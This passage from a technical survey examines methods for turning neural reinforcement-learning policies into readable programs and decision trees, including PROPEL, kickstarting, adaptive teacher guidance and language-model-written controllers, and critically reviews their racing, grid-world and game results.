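PROPEL requires actions that can be added together, like steering angles. The left and right pushes in cart-pole can't be added, so the method would need some changes, such as adding scores for each action instead. Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL with PID programs and with regression trees, whose leaves output numbers.

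### The regret bound and its assumptions

The theory describes performance by a cost J, which is low when a policy is good. Regret is the average cost of the programs from all the rounds minus the cost of the best program in the class. Its expected value is at most of order

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

The symbols have new meanings here:

- T is the number of rounds, not the number of steps in an episode.
- σ is a limit on the standard deviation of the gradient estimates, which are noisy because they come from a limited number of drives.
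- ε is a limit on the projection error, meaning the distance between the program that imitation returns and the closest program to the teacher in the class.
- β is a limit on the bias of the gradient estimates, meaning how far they are from the true gradient on average.

Suppose σ is 1, ε is 0.01 and β is 0. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 1.0 after one round and 0.14 after 100 rounds, and it never falls below 0.1. Imperfect copying therefore limits how good the programs get, but the errors don't build up from round to round. Any bias β would be added to the bound, and more rounds wouldn't reduce it.

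ε leaves out the distance between the teacher and the closest program, which could be large, because the proof assumes that the program class is convex, meaning that a blend of two policies in the class is also in the class. Moving to the closest point of a convex set never takes you further from any other point in it, including the best program. But a blend of two short programs usually isn't a short program. Verma and colleagues suggest allowing random mixtures of programs, which would fix the proof but make the policy harder to read.

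The proof also assumes that the cost J is convex in policy space, meaning that the cost of a blend of two policies is never more than the average of their costs. This is false for driving. If one policy steers left around an obstacle straight ahead and another steers right, their average drives into it.

In the racing experiments, the choice of starting program determined whether most of the cars finished. If the cost were convex, this choice would affect only how long training takes, because small improvements couldn't get stuck at a bad policy.

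A second version of the bound accounts for the small constant c by replacing σ with cσ and β with c²L², where L limits how quickly the gradient of the cost can change. This version can't hold for very small c. It implies that making c tiny removes nearly all the regret, but with a tiny c the network hardly changes how the car drives, so the program hardly improves in a fixed number of rounds. The theory is a reasonable argument for taking small steps and copying carefully, but we can't use it to predict how well PROPEL will do on a race track.

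### Starting from a network or from a program

The main experiment used five TORCS tracks and 25 random seeds per method. The table gives the median across runs of the best lap time in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. An entry of "Crashed" means that more than half of the runs crashed. Verma and colleagues treat NDPS as PROPEL stopped after its first copying step.

| Track | Neural driver | NDPS | PROPEL from a network | PROPEL from a hand-written program |
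|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24%) | 108.3 (24%) | 97.8 (12%) | 93.7 (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28%) | 126.8 (28%) | 108.1 (8%) | 119.2 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 (40%) | 163.3 (40%) | 140.5 (48%) | 147.3 (12%) |
| Ruudskogen | crashed (68%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (68%) | 124.6 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | crashed (92%) | crashed (92%) | crashed (92%) | 256.6 (16%) |

The paper's main comparison is between NDPS and PROPEL started from a hand-written program. This isn't quite fair to NDPS, because the hand-written program, a slow PID controller, already finished every track without crashing. NDPS had to copy networks that often crashed, and it crashed at the same rates they did.

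The two methods that began with a network, PROPEL and NDPS, are easier to compare. On the first three tracks, PROPEL's programs were 10% to 15% faster than those from NDPS, so repeating the loop does help. But repeating it didn't make up for the poor starting policies on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, and PROPEL crashed slightly more often than NDPS on Aalborg.

Another argument for PROPEL is that a network that can't learn a task by itself may still be a useful temporary teacher when it only has to improve a program that already works. On the Ruudskogen track, most neural drivers crashed, but PROPEL still cut the hand-written controller's lap time from 340 seconds to 125.

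Results for trees were similar. From the hand-written start, PROPEL's trees lapped G-Track in 78.3 seconds and E-Road in 79.4, compared with 83.6 and 87.5 for VIPER. PROPEL's trees were as fast as the neural driver on G-Track and about 10 seconds faster on E-Road. From a neural start, the trees still beat VIPER on these two tracks, but on Aalborg they crashed in 56% of runs, compared with 40% for VIPER.

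PROPEL's published accelerator program has the same form as the one above, but its central strip is 11 times wider, its two targets are 0.45 and 0.39, and its three coefficients are 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39. In this example, at least, the loop improved the numbers in a structure that NDPS had already found.

Two simpler tasks show how much a single round of copying can lose even when the teacher is good.

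| Method | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written start | 0.6 | −876 |
| Neural policy (DDPG) | 97.2 | −133 |
| NDPS | 67.0 | −436 |
| VIPER | 64.9 | −394 |
| PROPEL program | 95.6 | −188 |
| PROPEL tree | 96.6 | −139 |

PROPEL recovered most of the performance that the one-shot methods lost. However, the VIPER results may be weaker than they needed to be. VIPER's 16-leaf tree scored −207 in Vos and Verwer's two-action version of the task. The tasks differ somewhat, but having fewer actions should have made theirs harder, if anything.

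### Editing the previous program

PROPEL's copying step can take a lot of computation because it searches for a program in every round. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) starts each search from the previous program instead. The algorithm goes through every expression in the program, tries replacing it with other small expressions of the right type (such as "number" or "true or false"), and keeps the edit that makes the program best match the teacher. Checking types rules out many meaningless programs in advance. The replacement may contain the old expression, so a program can grow well beyond what one search could find. In a preliminary test, 20 rounds of such edits examined about as many programs as a single round that allowed expressions one level deeper.

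After each edit, the algorithm adds data from the new program, as in DAgger, and searches again. The test task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. After four rounds of imitating a neural teacher, the algorithm had this program, where θ is the angle from upright and θ̇ the angular velocity:

torque = sin θ × cos(exp(sign(θ̇ + exp(cos θ)² − 1)))

The paper calls this policy simple and interpretable, but readers have to do some arithmetic to see what it does. The sign function returns 1 or −1 (or 0 in the borderline case), so the factor to the right of the multiplication sign is about −0.91 or 0.93. The program therefore applies a torque of about −0.91 sin θ when the expression inside the sign function is positive, and 0.93 sin θ when it is negative. An if-statement would be much easier to follow.

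By round 56, the program had grown to 121 function calls and arguments. It resembled the network more closely, but its return was only slightly higher and it was far harder to understand. The short program would therefore be a better replacement for the network, though the long one might be a better surrogate. The paper proposes retraining the teacher between searches, as PROPEL does, but doesn't test this, so its results concern only the copying step.

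### Do programs generalize better?

Many researchers also expect programs to work better than networks in situations outside the training data. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) presents this as an established advantage and attributes it to the programming language's restrictions. Racing results from 2018 look like strong support. The NDPS programs finished all four unseen tracks that Verma and colleagues tried, while the neural drivers crashed on every one.

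The 2019 results are less one-sided. Of the 20 ways to train on one of the five tracks and test on another, PROPEL's programs usually finished in 10, its trees in 5 and the neural drivers in 2. Eight of the neural failures came from drivers trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, most of which couldn't even finish the track they were trained on.

Speed is another possible explanation. The hand-written PID controller completed all five tracks without crashing, presumably because it was so slow. The 2018 program trained on Aalborg finished Alpine-2, but PROPEL's somewhat faster programs trained on Aalborg mostly crashed there.

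Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* by training slower neural drivers. They kept the algorithm and the 29 sensors but halved the reward for driving forward along the track, leaving the penalties for moving sideways and being off centre unchanged. Of the 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete a lap. Of those 13, 10 also finished one unseen track and 9 finished the other. Of the 15 trained on Aalborg, 4 learned to complete a lap, and all 4 finished both unseen tracks.

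The new drivers needed 77 seconds on the easier track, compared with 54 for the original network and 61 for the program. On Aalborg, they needed 144 seconds, slower than the original network but faster than the program's 158. So a network can generalize to these tracks without being slower than the program. But the networks did so unreliably. Counting those that never learned to complete a lap, only about 30% finished any given unseen track, whereas NDPS had earlier succeeded in all three runs. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that NDPS and PROPEL would stop generalizing if they got better at maximizing reward on the training track. PROPEL's crashes on Alpine-2 are consistent with this, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

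Rajabpour and colleagues made a different change in Karel, a grid world in which a simulated robot moves around and handles markers. In earlier work, programs found by a method called LEAPS had worked on much larger grids than those used in training, and networks had not. But the programs could only check their immediate surroundings, such as whether the next cell was free, while some of the networks received the whole grid as input. Other networks had the local view but used a kind of memory that is hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network without memory the local view plus its own last action. The scores below are average returns, with a maximum of 1, on 100 × 100 grids after training on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids.

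| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with local view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair climber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Top-off | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

This is much stronger evidence than the racing result. With the local view, a network can learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. The earlier comparison did not separate the effect of using a program from the effect of receiving less input. Still, a person had to choose the right inputs for the network, whereas the NDPS search itself selected the two of 29 sensors that the accelerator program uses.

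Programs may have an advantage on the third benchmark, leaving a tight parking space. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 small state machines and 15 neural networks as policies, then tested them on narrower spaces. Two of the state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the networks did. That difference could easily be luck. If each network also had a 1 in 15 chance of solving every case, there would still be about a 36% chance that none of the 15 did. On average, the networks solved 18% of the test cases and the state machines 16%, so neither generalized well.

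A 2026 version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, concludes more firmly that, with suitable training, networks can match or exceed programs on all three benchmarks. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) It argues that generalization requires a policy class that contains a general solution and a search method that can find it, and that programs and networks both met the first condition in these tasks. More recent neural racing results also suggest that the 2018 drivers were a weak baseline. Grooten (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, reports a single neural policy that can race 100 unseen vehicles in the game Gran Turismo 7, although new vehicles are a different test from new tracks.

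The re-examination doesn't affect the case for programs as policies that people can read and verify, or PROPEL's improvement over one-shot copying. It also didn't repeat an earlier test of faulty sensors, in which Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and track-position readings half the time on CG-Speedway-1. The network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976. Slower driving might explain some of that gap too.

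Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalize better on tasks that need a data structure such as a queue, which networks have trouble learning. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall isn't enough. They used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. This program solved every test maze at both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100, while a network with memory averaged about 0.1 out of 1 at either size.

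But this comparison has the same problem that the paper found in the earlier ones. The task is meant for an agent that senses only the neighbouring cells, yet the language model's prompt included instructions for reading the position of every wall and the goal, and the winning program uses those positions to plan its route. A fair test would give the network the same information or restrict the program to the neighbouring cells.

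## Reducing the teacher's influence as the student improves

PROPEL gets better programs by improving the teacher. Another option is to keep the teacher fixed, train the student on both imitation and reward, and rely less on the teacher as training goes on.

Imitation alone doesn't train a student to do better than its teacher, because the loss is lowest when the student copies every decision, including the bad ones. Suppose the teacher is a cart-pole network that pushes left in a state where pushing right would keep the pole up longer. A student that pushes right gets more reward, but cloning and DAgger both count its choice as an error. VIPER's weights are never negative, so they change only the size of the penalty.

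The exact loss behind VIPER, V(s) − Q(s, student's action), is negative when the student's action is better than the teacher's, so it could in principle encourage the student to improve on the teacher. But a deep Q-network teacher already picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value, so no action is better according to its own estimates.

### Beating a half-trained teacher without reward

Distilled students sometimes beat their teachers anyway. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) give an example in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. They trained a PPO network to prevent overloads on a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines by changing how equipment connects at the substations. The network chooses from 219 possible actions. They then distilled it into a decision tree with at most 100 leaves, and into a random forest, which combines the votes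 of 100 larger trees.

The training data covered only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each state, Dmitruka and Freivalds sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities and used them as labels. The students had no reward training. The table shows how each controller performed in 100 new episodes of up to three weeks, or 6,048 five-minute steps.

| Controller | Mean reward | Mean steps survived | Full three-week runs |
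|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,821 | 1,584 | 3 |
| PPO teacher | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest three explanations:

- The teacher was only partly trained and still chose its actions at random, while the students always take the same action in the same state.
- The students spent all their capacity on stressed states, where decisions matter.
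- Trees are good at using yes-or-no facts about which equipment is connected where, and these facts may be a simpler guide to switching than the line loads that the teacher mostly relied on.

The teacher's randomness seems the most convincing explanation. At the end of training, its choices were about as random as an even draw among four actions. Suppose it picks the right action in a stressed state with probability 0.6. It then has only a 0.6% chance of getting ten such states in a row right, while a tree that learns the most common label gets all ten right. Always taking the same network's most probable action would be a simple way to check this, but the main results don't include that comparison.

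The other two have less support. Dmitruka and Freivalds didn't train a student on unfiltered data. The difference in inputs shows that the tree and the network work differently, but it doesn't show that the tree's inputs are better.

The details of the tree may not matter much either. The tree chose the teacher's most probable action in 78% of test states and the forest did so in only 63%, yet their total survival times differed by two steps out of about 472,800. One leaf contains almost 90% of the tree's training samples and always reconfigures the same substation. A controller that used only this action would have been a useful baseline.

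A tree trained only to copy its teacher can remove the randomness from the teacher's decisions, but if the teacher's most common action in some state is wrong, the tree will make that mistake every time. To find a better action that the teacher rarely takes, the tree has to learn from reward.

### How reward and imitation come into conflict

The usual way to add reward is to train the student on the combined objective given earlier, which is the reinforcement learning loss plus λH, where H is the mismatch between teacher and student.

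Early in training, both terms mostly favour the same changes. An untrained student drops the pole almost at once, and copying a competent teacher is a quick way to fix that. But once the student can handle the states that the teacher handles well, most of the remaining gains are in states that the teacher handles badly, where the two terms conflict.

Take one such state. The teacher pushes left with probability 0.9, but a push to the right would raise the return by 1. If p is the student's probability of pushing left, the combined loss in this state is, up to a constant,

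p + λ × [ −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p) ]

The reward term is lowest at p = 0, and the imitation term is lowest at p = 0.9. The value of λ determines where the total is lowest.

| Teacher weight λ | Student's final probability of the wrong push |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the student keeps making the wrong push 68% of the time, however long it trains. The penalty makes the student worse even where the teacher favors the better push. If pushing left were better by the same margin, a student with λ = 1 would still push right about 5% of the time, because the teacher does so 10% of the time.

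These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards. If the better push were worth 10 instead of 1, λ = 1 would have the same effect as λ = 0.1 does here. A value of λ from one paper therefore means little in another.

### Kickstarting

Schmitt and colleagues introduced this objective in 2018 and called it "kickstarting". Their aim was to save computation when training large networks, not to make policies interpretable. They used 30 tasks in a 3D simulator, including mazes, foraging and laser tag. The score is an average over the tasks, with each task's result capped at 100, which is human level.

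The teacher was a small network with two convolutional layers (layers that process images), and the student had 15. After 10 billion steps, the student scored 56.9, compared with 39.7 for its teacher.

Most of this gap comes from the student's size, because the same large network scored 51.9 without a teacher. Kickstarting added the last five points and made early training much faster. The student reached a score of 30 after 0.13 billion steps instead of 0.99 billion, and 50 after 5.3 billion instead of 8.1 billion.

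To set λ, Schmitt and colleagues used population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel with different settings. The method periodically compares each agent with another chosen at random and, if the other is clearly better, replaces the first agent's weights and settings with the other's. It also makes small random changes to the settings to try new values. In the best run, λ had fallen almost to zero after 2 billion steps, so the student trained almost entirely on reward for the remaining 8 billion.

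They also tried setting λ by hand.

| Teacher weight | Score after 1 billion steps | Score after 10 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion steps | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion steps | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion steps | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion steps | 40.7 | 60.5 |
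| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion steps | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion steps | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Tuned by population-based training | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After 1 billion steps, all the kickstarted students had about the same score, including those with a constant weight on imitating the teacher. By the end of training, the constant-weight students had stalled just above their teacher, about 11 points below a student trained without a teacher. A weight that fell to zero too slowly could also do harm. Small differences in the table probably don't mean much, since each score averages only the three best agents in a population.

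Schmitt and colleagues also trained a student with a separate expert teacher for each task. It scored 73.8, far more than the student trained with the single small teacher. A student that only imitated the experts, without learning from reward, did clearly worse, and the gap widened over time.

In one laser-tag task, the student surpassed a teacher that had failed to learn. The maze had only one opponent, and the agent met it so rarely that it got almost no reward. The expert for a version with three opponents did learn. The student picked up the skill from that expert and mastered both versions, while the λ for the failed expert quickly dropped to zero.

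### Deciding when to let go of the teacher

A fixed schedule is the simplest rule for lowering λ, and the best ones in the table beat population-based training. But good and bad schedules look much alike. Without trying several, it would have been hard to tell that 2 billion steps was about right when λ started at 1 but too slow when it started at 2. Population-based training avoids this guesswork but requires a whole population of agents, and each of Schmitt and colleagues' agents used 150 copies of the environment. The extra computation would hardly matter for a small tree on cart-pole.

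*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence that a network's early training, when its data keep changing, can permanently harm its performance in new situations. The paper's method, ITER, therefore repeatedly trains a new network to imitate the current one, replaces the current one with it, and continues reinforcement learning. Each time, the weight on matching the teacher's action probabilities falls linearly from 1 to 0, while the student keeps training on the reward losses.

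Igl and colleagues lengthened this phase until performance no longer dropped when the student took over. This is sensible when the student can match the teacher, as it can in ITER because both are networks of the same kind. ITER improved results on unseen levels of several games, including some where it made no difference on the training levels.

A rule from October 2026 measures whether the teacher is still useful. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, divide each training episode into blocks of 100 steps. Before each block, a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student will control it. They use λ for the teacher's probability of getting a block, so their λ is a share of control and not a weight on imitation. The method works like this:

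1. On its own blocks, the student learns from reward.
2. On the teacher's blocks, it learns to imitate the teacher's actions.
3. After each batch, the algorithm compares how well the two kinds of block turned out. It raises the teacher's share if the teacher's blocks were better by more than a set margin, and lowers it otherwise.
4. When the share reaches zero, the student continues with ordinary reinforcement learning.

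The blocks have to be fairly long because the result of a single action depends mostly on what happens next. In the reported measurements, one-step blocks gave almost no information about which policy was better.

The margin is also essential. Without it, the teacher's share stops changing once the student is exactly as good as the teacher. On 13 of 25 control tasks, the share then never reached zero, and performance stayed at about the teacher's level. Affinita and colleagues set the margin to 0.3 standard deviations of the blocks' results, ignoring a constant factor. If the standard deviation is 10, the margin is 3, so the teacher's share rises when its blocks are better by 5 and falls when they are better by only 2. The student can therefore take over slightly before it catches up. A margin ten times larger removed the teacher after an average of 0.6 million steps, which was too early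 to get the full benefit.

Affinita and colleagues compared the method with others on 34 tasks, using imperfect teachers and 20 million steps per run. The first column of results gives the steps needed to reach 75% of the best final return that any method achieved. The second column is scaled so that the best method's return on each task is 1.

| Method | Median steps needed (millions) | Average final return |
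|---|---|---|
| Measured teacher's share | 5.1 | 0.96 |
| Teacher plays the start of each episode, for less and less time | 5.8 | 0.89 |
| Cloning first, then reward | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Teacher's share falls to 0 over 1 million steps | 7.0 | 0.82 |
| Teacher's share falls to 0 over 2.5 million steps | 6.6 | 0.85 |
| Teacher's share falls to 0 over 5 million steps | 8.7 | 0.86 |
| Kickstarting | 10.1 | 0.79 |
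| Reward only | 11.9 | 0.67 |

The three fixed schedules use the same blocks and imitation term as the new method, so they are the fairest comparison. Measuring the teacher's usefulness clearly helped, and none of the fixed schedules was best on every group of tasks. The kickstarting result is harder to interpret because these runs were far shorter than the 10-billion-step runs from 2018.

The rule also phases out a worse teacher sooner. In a pole swing-up task, Affinita and colleagues used a planning algorithm as the teacher and gave it increasingly wrong values for the masses of the cart and pole. The teacher's share reached zero after 9.8 million steps when the masses were exact, and after 2.2 million when they were 90% too low.

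A teacher that always fails can still help a student learn. In a continuous version of frozen lake, the teacher planned the shortest route to the goal but ignored the slippery ice, so it fell into a hole every time. A student trained only on reward never left the start. With the new method, the student kept the general route but learned to avoid the holes, and it reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes, compared with 4% for kickstarting. This is only one map, designed to be hard to explore, but it shows that a student needs to be able to depart from its teacher where the teacher is wrong.

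The new rule still requires some tuning because the imitation term in step 2 has its own weight, which Affinita and colleagues set separately for each group of tasks. On simulated humanoids, the student learned nothing without this term, but too much weight on it held students back.

### Proximal Policy Distillation

Keeping λ constant isn't always as harmful as it was in kickstarting. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (PPD; Spigler, 2024) adds an imitation penalty with a constant λ to PPO. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update, and PPD limits the imitation term in a similar way, so it can reuse each batch of the student's experience several times without changing the policy too abruptly.

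Spigler distilled PPO teachers for 11 Atari games, four simulated robots and four games with randomly generated levels. The table gives the students' scores as a multiple of the teacher's, averaged over all 19 environments.

| Size of the student network | Imitation only, teacher plays | Imitation only, student plays | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter of the teacher's | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
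| Same as the teacher's | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Three to seven times the teacher's | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.14 |

The larger students outperformed their teachers by 14% with PPD and by 7% with imitation alone, so learning from reward accounts for at most half of the improvement. It may account for less, since the imitation-only methods used each batch of experience only once.

The smaller students, which are the closest to a tree or short program, stayed slightly below their teachers on average, even with reward. Their scores differed widely between tasks, with 1.06 on Atari but only 0.75 on the randomly generated levels.

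Reward helped more when the teacher was bad. Spigler damaged some teachers by adding random noise to their weights, which cut their scores on four Atari games to 41% of the original. Students that only imitated these teachers reached 46%. On the generated levels, the damaged teachers kept 67% of their original scores, and students that imitated them while playing the game themselves reached 63%. PPD's students outperformed their damaged teachers, regaining much but not all of the lost performance.

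Spigler also tried values of λ from 0.5 to 5. Higher values made learning faster at first, and lower values produced better students by the end. This fits the worked example, but the effect was fairly small. One possible reason is that the students trained for only 2 million steps, since Schmitt and colleagues' students with a constant weight also looked fine early in training. Spigler suggests changing λ during training as future work.

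### Trees and programs trained on reward after imitation

Apart from the power-grid trees, all the students in this section so far are neural networks. Some work trains interpretable students first by imitation and then on reward, but most of it drops the teacher all at once.

The most direct example for trees is Costa (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees*. The method has three stages:

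1. Copy a neural teacher into a tree with DAgger.
2. Prune the tree by replacing a node with one of its branches wherever this doesn't reduce performance in the task.
3. Add the pruned tree to a population of random trees, and evolve the population on reward for up to 200 generations. Random edits change a threshold, swap an action, or add or remove a test.

The evolution maximizes

(average return) − (standard deviation of the return) − α × (number of nodes)

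With α = 0.1, a five-node cart-pole tree that always scores 500 gets 499.5 after the size penalty. A larger tree's return has to be high enough or consistent enough to offset its larger penalty. Disagreeing with the teacher is not penalized at this stage, so the search can keep any edit that does better than the teacher's choice.

Costa's method solved mountain car, a task where a car must build up speed to leave a valley. The tree it used had seven nodes, about half the size of the smallest tree reported before. The method also found a readable tree that lands a simulated spacecraft successfully at least 90% of the time. On a simulated maize field, where the policy sets how much fertilizer to apply each day, its trees matched the best neural policies.

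On cart-pole, evolution found a five-node tree with a perfect score with or without imitation, though it needed more generations when it started only from random trees. Costa reports that the imitated start was instrumental on harder tasks. The pruning step will let some harmful cuts through by luck, because it accepts a cut if either of two noisy measures of performance hasn't fallen, but Costa retested the final trees on 1,000 new episodes each.

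Programs can benefit from imitation even when the teacher is very weak. In *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022) searched for programs that play Can't Stop, a dice game in which players decide after each roll whether to bank their progress or risk it on another roll. The search makes random edits to a program and keeps most of the ones that help. For the first hour it imitated three recorded games, and for the rest of the two days it maximized the win rate against a strong hand-designed program.

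One of the imitated players chose its moves at random and won only 2.8% of its games against that program. Copying it still helped, because even a random player sometimes stops and banks its progress. A program that reproduces this behavior needs code that adds up some score for the current turn and compares it with a threshold. The later search could then keep this structure and improve the scoring. Only searches that began with imitation found programs that won more than half their games.

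Medeiros and colleagues got much better results when they measured imitation by comparing the positions the players ended up with than by counting matching actions. Stopping is rare, so a program that never stops matches a good player on most moves but still plays terribly. VIPER's weights address a similar problem.

A search for programs that play the strategy game MicroRTS reduced the teacher's influence without λ or a schedule. The search ranks programs by their wins against a fixed opponent and uses similarity to the teacher only to break ties. At first every program loses, so imitation guides the whole search. Once some programs win, imitation only decides between programs with equal results.

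The opponent had won the latest MicroRTS competition, and two of the three imitated players had never beaten it. The search still found programs that beat it on all four maps, while searches without imitation failed on the largest ones. These programs only had to beat one opponent, in two matches per test, so they may not be strong players in general.

Some methods take only part of the policy from the teacher. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023) uses a neural policy to select promising logical rules from a space too large to search in full. It then gives the rules random initial weights and trains them on reward. The student learns these weights without imitating the teacher, but it can't use a good rule that the teacher's guidance left out.

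Differentiable decision trees look like the best candidates for a gradual reduction in λ, because their action probabilities change smoothly and the kickstarting penalty would work on them unchanged. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) trains such a tree with PPO and encourages each test to rely on only a few inputs. It also reviews earlier work in which the teacher is a person's written description of a policy, and the tree starts from that description and then trains on reward.

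The main danger is the hardening step. In *CDT*, soft trees that imitated a cart-pole controller scored a perfect 500, but only about 40 after hardening, at depths of 2, 3 and 4. Reward training could therefore improve the soft tree and still leave the hard one useless. Direct optimizers that keep the tree hard throughout, such as SYMPOL and Vos and Verwer's DTPO, avoid this problem and should be able to start from a distilled tree. There seems to be no published test of this, or of any tree or program trained with a gradually falling λ.

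The rules developed for networks may also need changing for small trees, which might never perform nearly as well as their teacher. Affinita and colleagues' rule could then keep the teacher indefinitely, because the teacher would always outperform the tree by more than the margin. In the TunnelVision task described earlier, a lasting penalty for departing from the teacher made the student fail every time. For a small tree, it is probably safer to set a deadline for λ to reach zero, even if the teacher still performs better.

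## Language models as the source of an interpretable policy

Nearly all the teachers so far were policies for the task at hand, usually networks trained on it. A large language model (LLM), by contrast, can often write a usable program for landing a spacecraft before anyone trains a network to do it, because its training text includes a great deal of code and advice about control. Researchers call some of this work "distillation" even when nothing imitates the language model's decisions.

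| Use of the large model | Does a student imitate it? | Its role afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It writes a decision tree and revises it after play | Not decision by decision | None |
| It writes control programs, and reward selects among them | No | None |
| A weight-sparse network trains to match it | Yes, including its internal activity | It stays in use, and people study it |

### A tree written by a language model

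*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Co-π-tree, a method for the cooking game Overcooked-AI. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The policy controls one cook and has to cooperate with partners it has not played with before.

The policy consists of two trees. The first predicts what the partner is about to do. For example, a partner who has just picked up an onion will probably put it in a pot. The second takes this prediction and the state of the kitchen, and picks one of six actions, such as "pick up a dish". Hand-written code then works out the steps across the kitchen.

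The language model GPT-4o writes both trees in a loop:

1. Write the prediction tree in words, then the action tree.
2. Translate both into Python.
3. Play with a partner, and record the score and a description of what happened.
4. Keep the new trees if they score at least as well as the best earlier ones. Otherwise go back to those.
5. Have GPT-4o name the one branch that did the most damage and suggest a local repair, then return to step 1.

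The loop runs ten times. In a published example from a small kitchen, three repairs raised the score from 160.0 to 186.7. One repair is a rule against fetching a dish for a finished soup while another pot still needs onions. This kitchen has only one pot, so that situation shouldn't arise, and the gain probably came from the other repairs or from chance. Another repair is a rule that an agent holding a dish should pick up an onion when all the pots are idle. This isn't allowed, because a cook can hold only one item. The Python version may block the move, but the mistake is easy to find in the tree and would be very hard to find in a network's weights.

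The table averages the rewards over five kitchens and both player positions, with AI partners.

| Method | Average reward | Language model queries during play |
|---|---|---|
| Co-π-tree | 153.6 | None |
| Co-π-tree without the repairs | 142.1 | None |
| CausalPlan | 144.4 | Throughout |
| ProAgent | 142.3 | Throughout |
| Best neural policy (COLE) | 119.2 | None |

The paper's headline gain of 35.4% is over the mean of eight other methods, some of them weak. Co-π-tree's lead over the best one, CausalPlan, is about 6%, or half a soup per episode. GPT-4o's first draft performed about as well as the methods that query a language model throughout the game, and the repairs added another 8%.

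The clearest benefit is speed. Co-π-tree cut the time per decision by 97.1% compared with the average of CausalPlan and ProAgent. It also needed 77.7% fewer queries over a complete run, and it needs no further queries for additional games. ProAgent was too slow to include in the tests with human partners, where the full version of Co-π-tree had the highest average reward in all five kitchens. With AI partners, a version whose action tree ignored the prediction did just as well as the full version, at 155.0.

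Co-π-tree is distillation only in a loose sense. It selects trees by their score rather than fitting one to a record of GPT-4o's decisions in thousands of kitchen states, so fidelity to GPT-4o isn't defined. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) does train a student on a language model's decisions. The student is a small recurrent network, which is fast but not readable, though the same recorded decisions could in principle train a tree.

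### Programs selected by reward

Other work uses no teacher and has the language model write the policy as a program. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write and revise Python programs for LunarLander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. The search keeps a population of ten programs, scores each by its average reward over ten episodes, and prompts GPT-4o to change or combine the better ones.

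The best program has 59 lines and divides the descent into three phases. Above a height of 0.6, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0. This speed threshold drops to 0.5 between heights of 0.6 and 0.2, and to 0.2 below that. The remaining rules correct tilt and sideways drift. An engineer could check or change any of these numbers directly.

This program averaged a reward of 143.6 and PPO averaged 214, each with about a million simulation steps. The program landed successfully in 70% of episodes and PPO in 60%. Guo and colleagues emphasize the landings, but if the rates come from ten episodes, as the average rewards do, the difference is a single landing. Costa's evolved tree, which began as a copy of a network, succeeded at least 90% of the time.

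The information in the prompt greatly affected the results. With about 45 queries each, two search methods that gave GPT-4o little feedback beyond scores averaged 9.1 and 6.2. A third, which described how the episodes had failed and added hints about the task, averaged 66.6.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, use a simpler loop for Atari games. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and velocities, and writes a program. After each episode it gets a record of the play and the score, and revises the program, up to 20 times. In Pong, an early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five time steps later:

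```
target = ball_height + 5 * ball_vertical_speed
```

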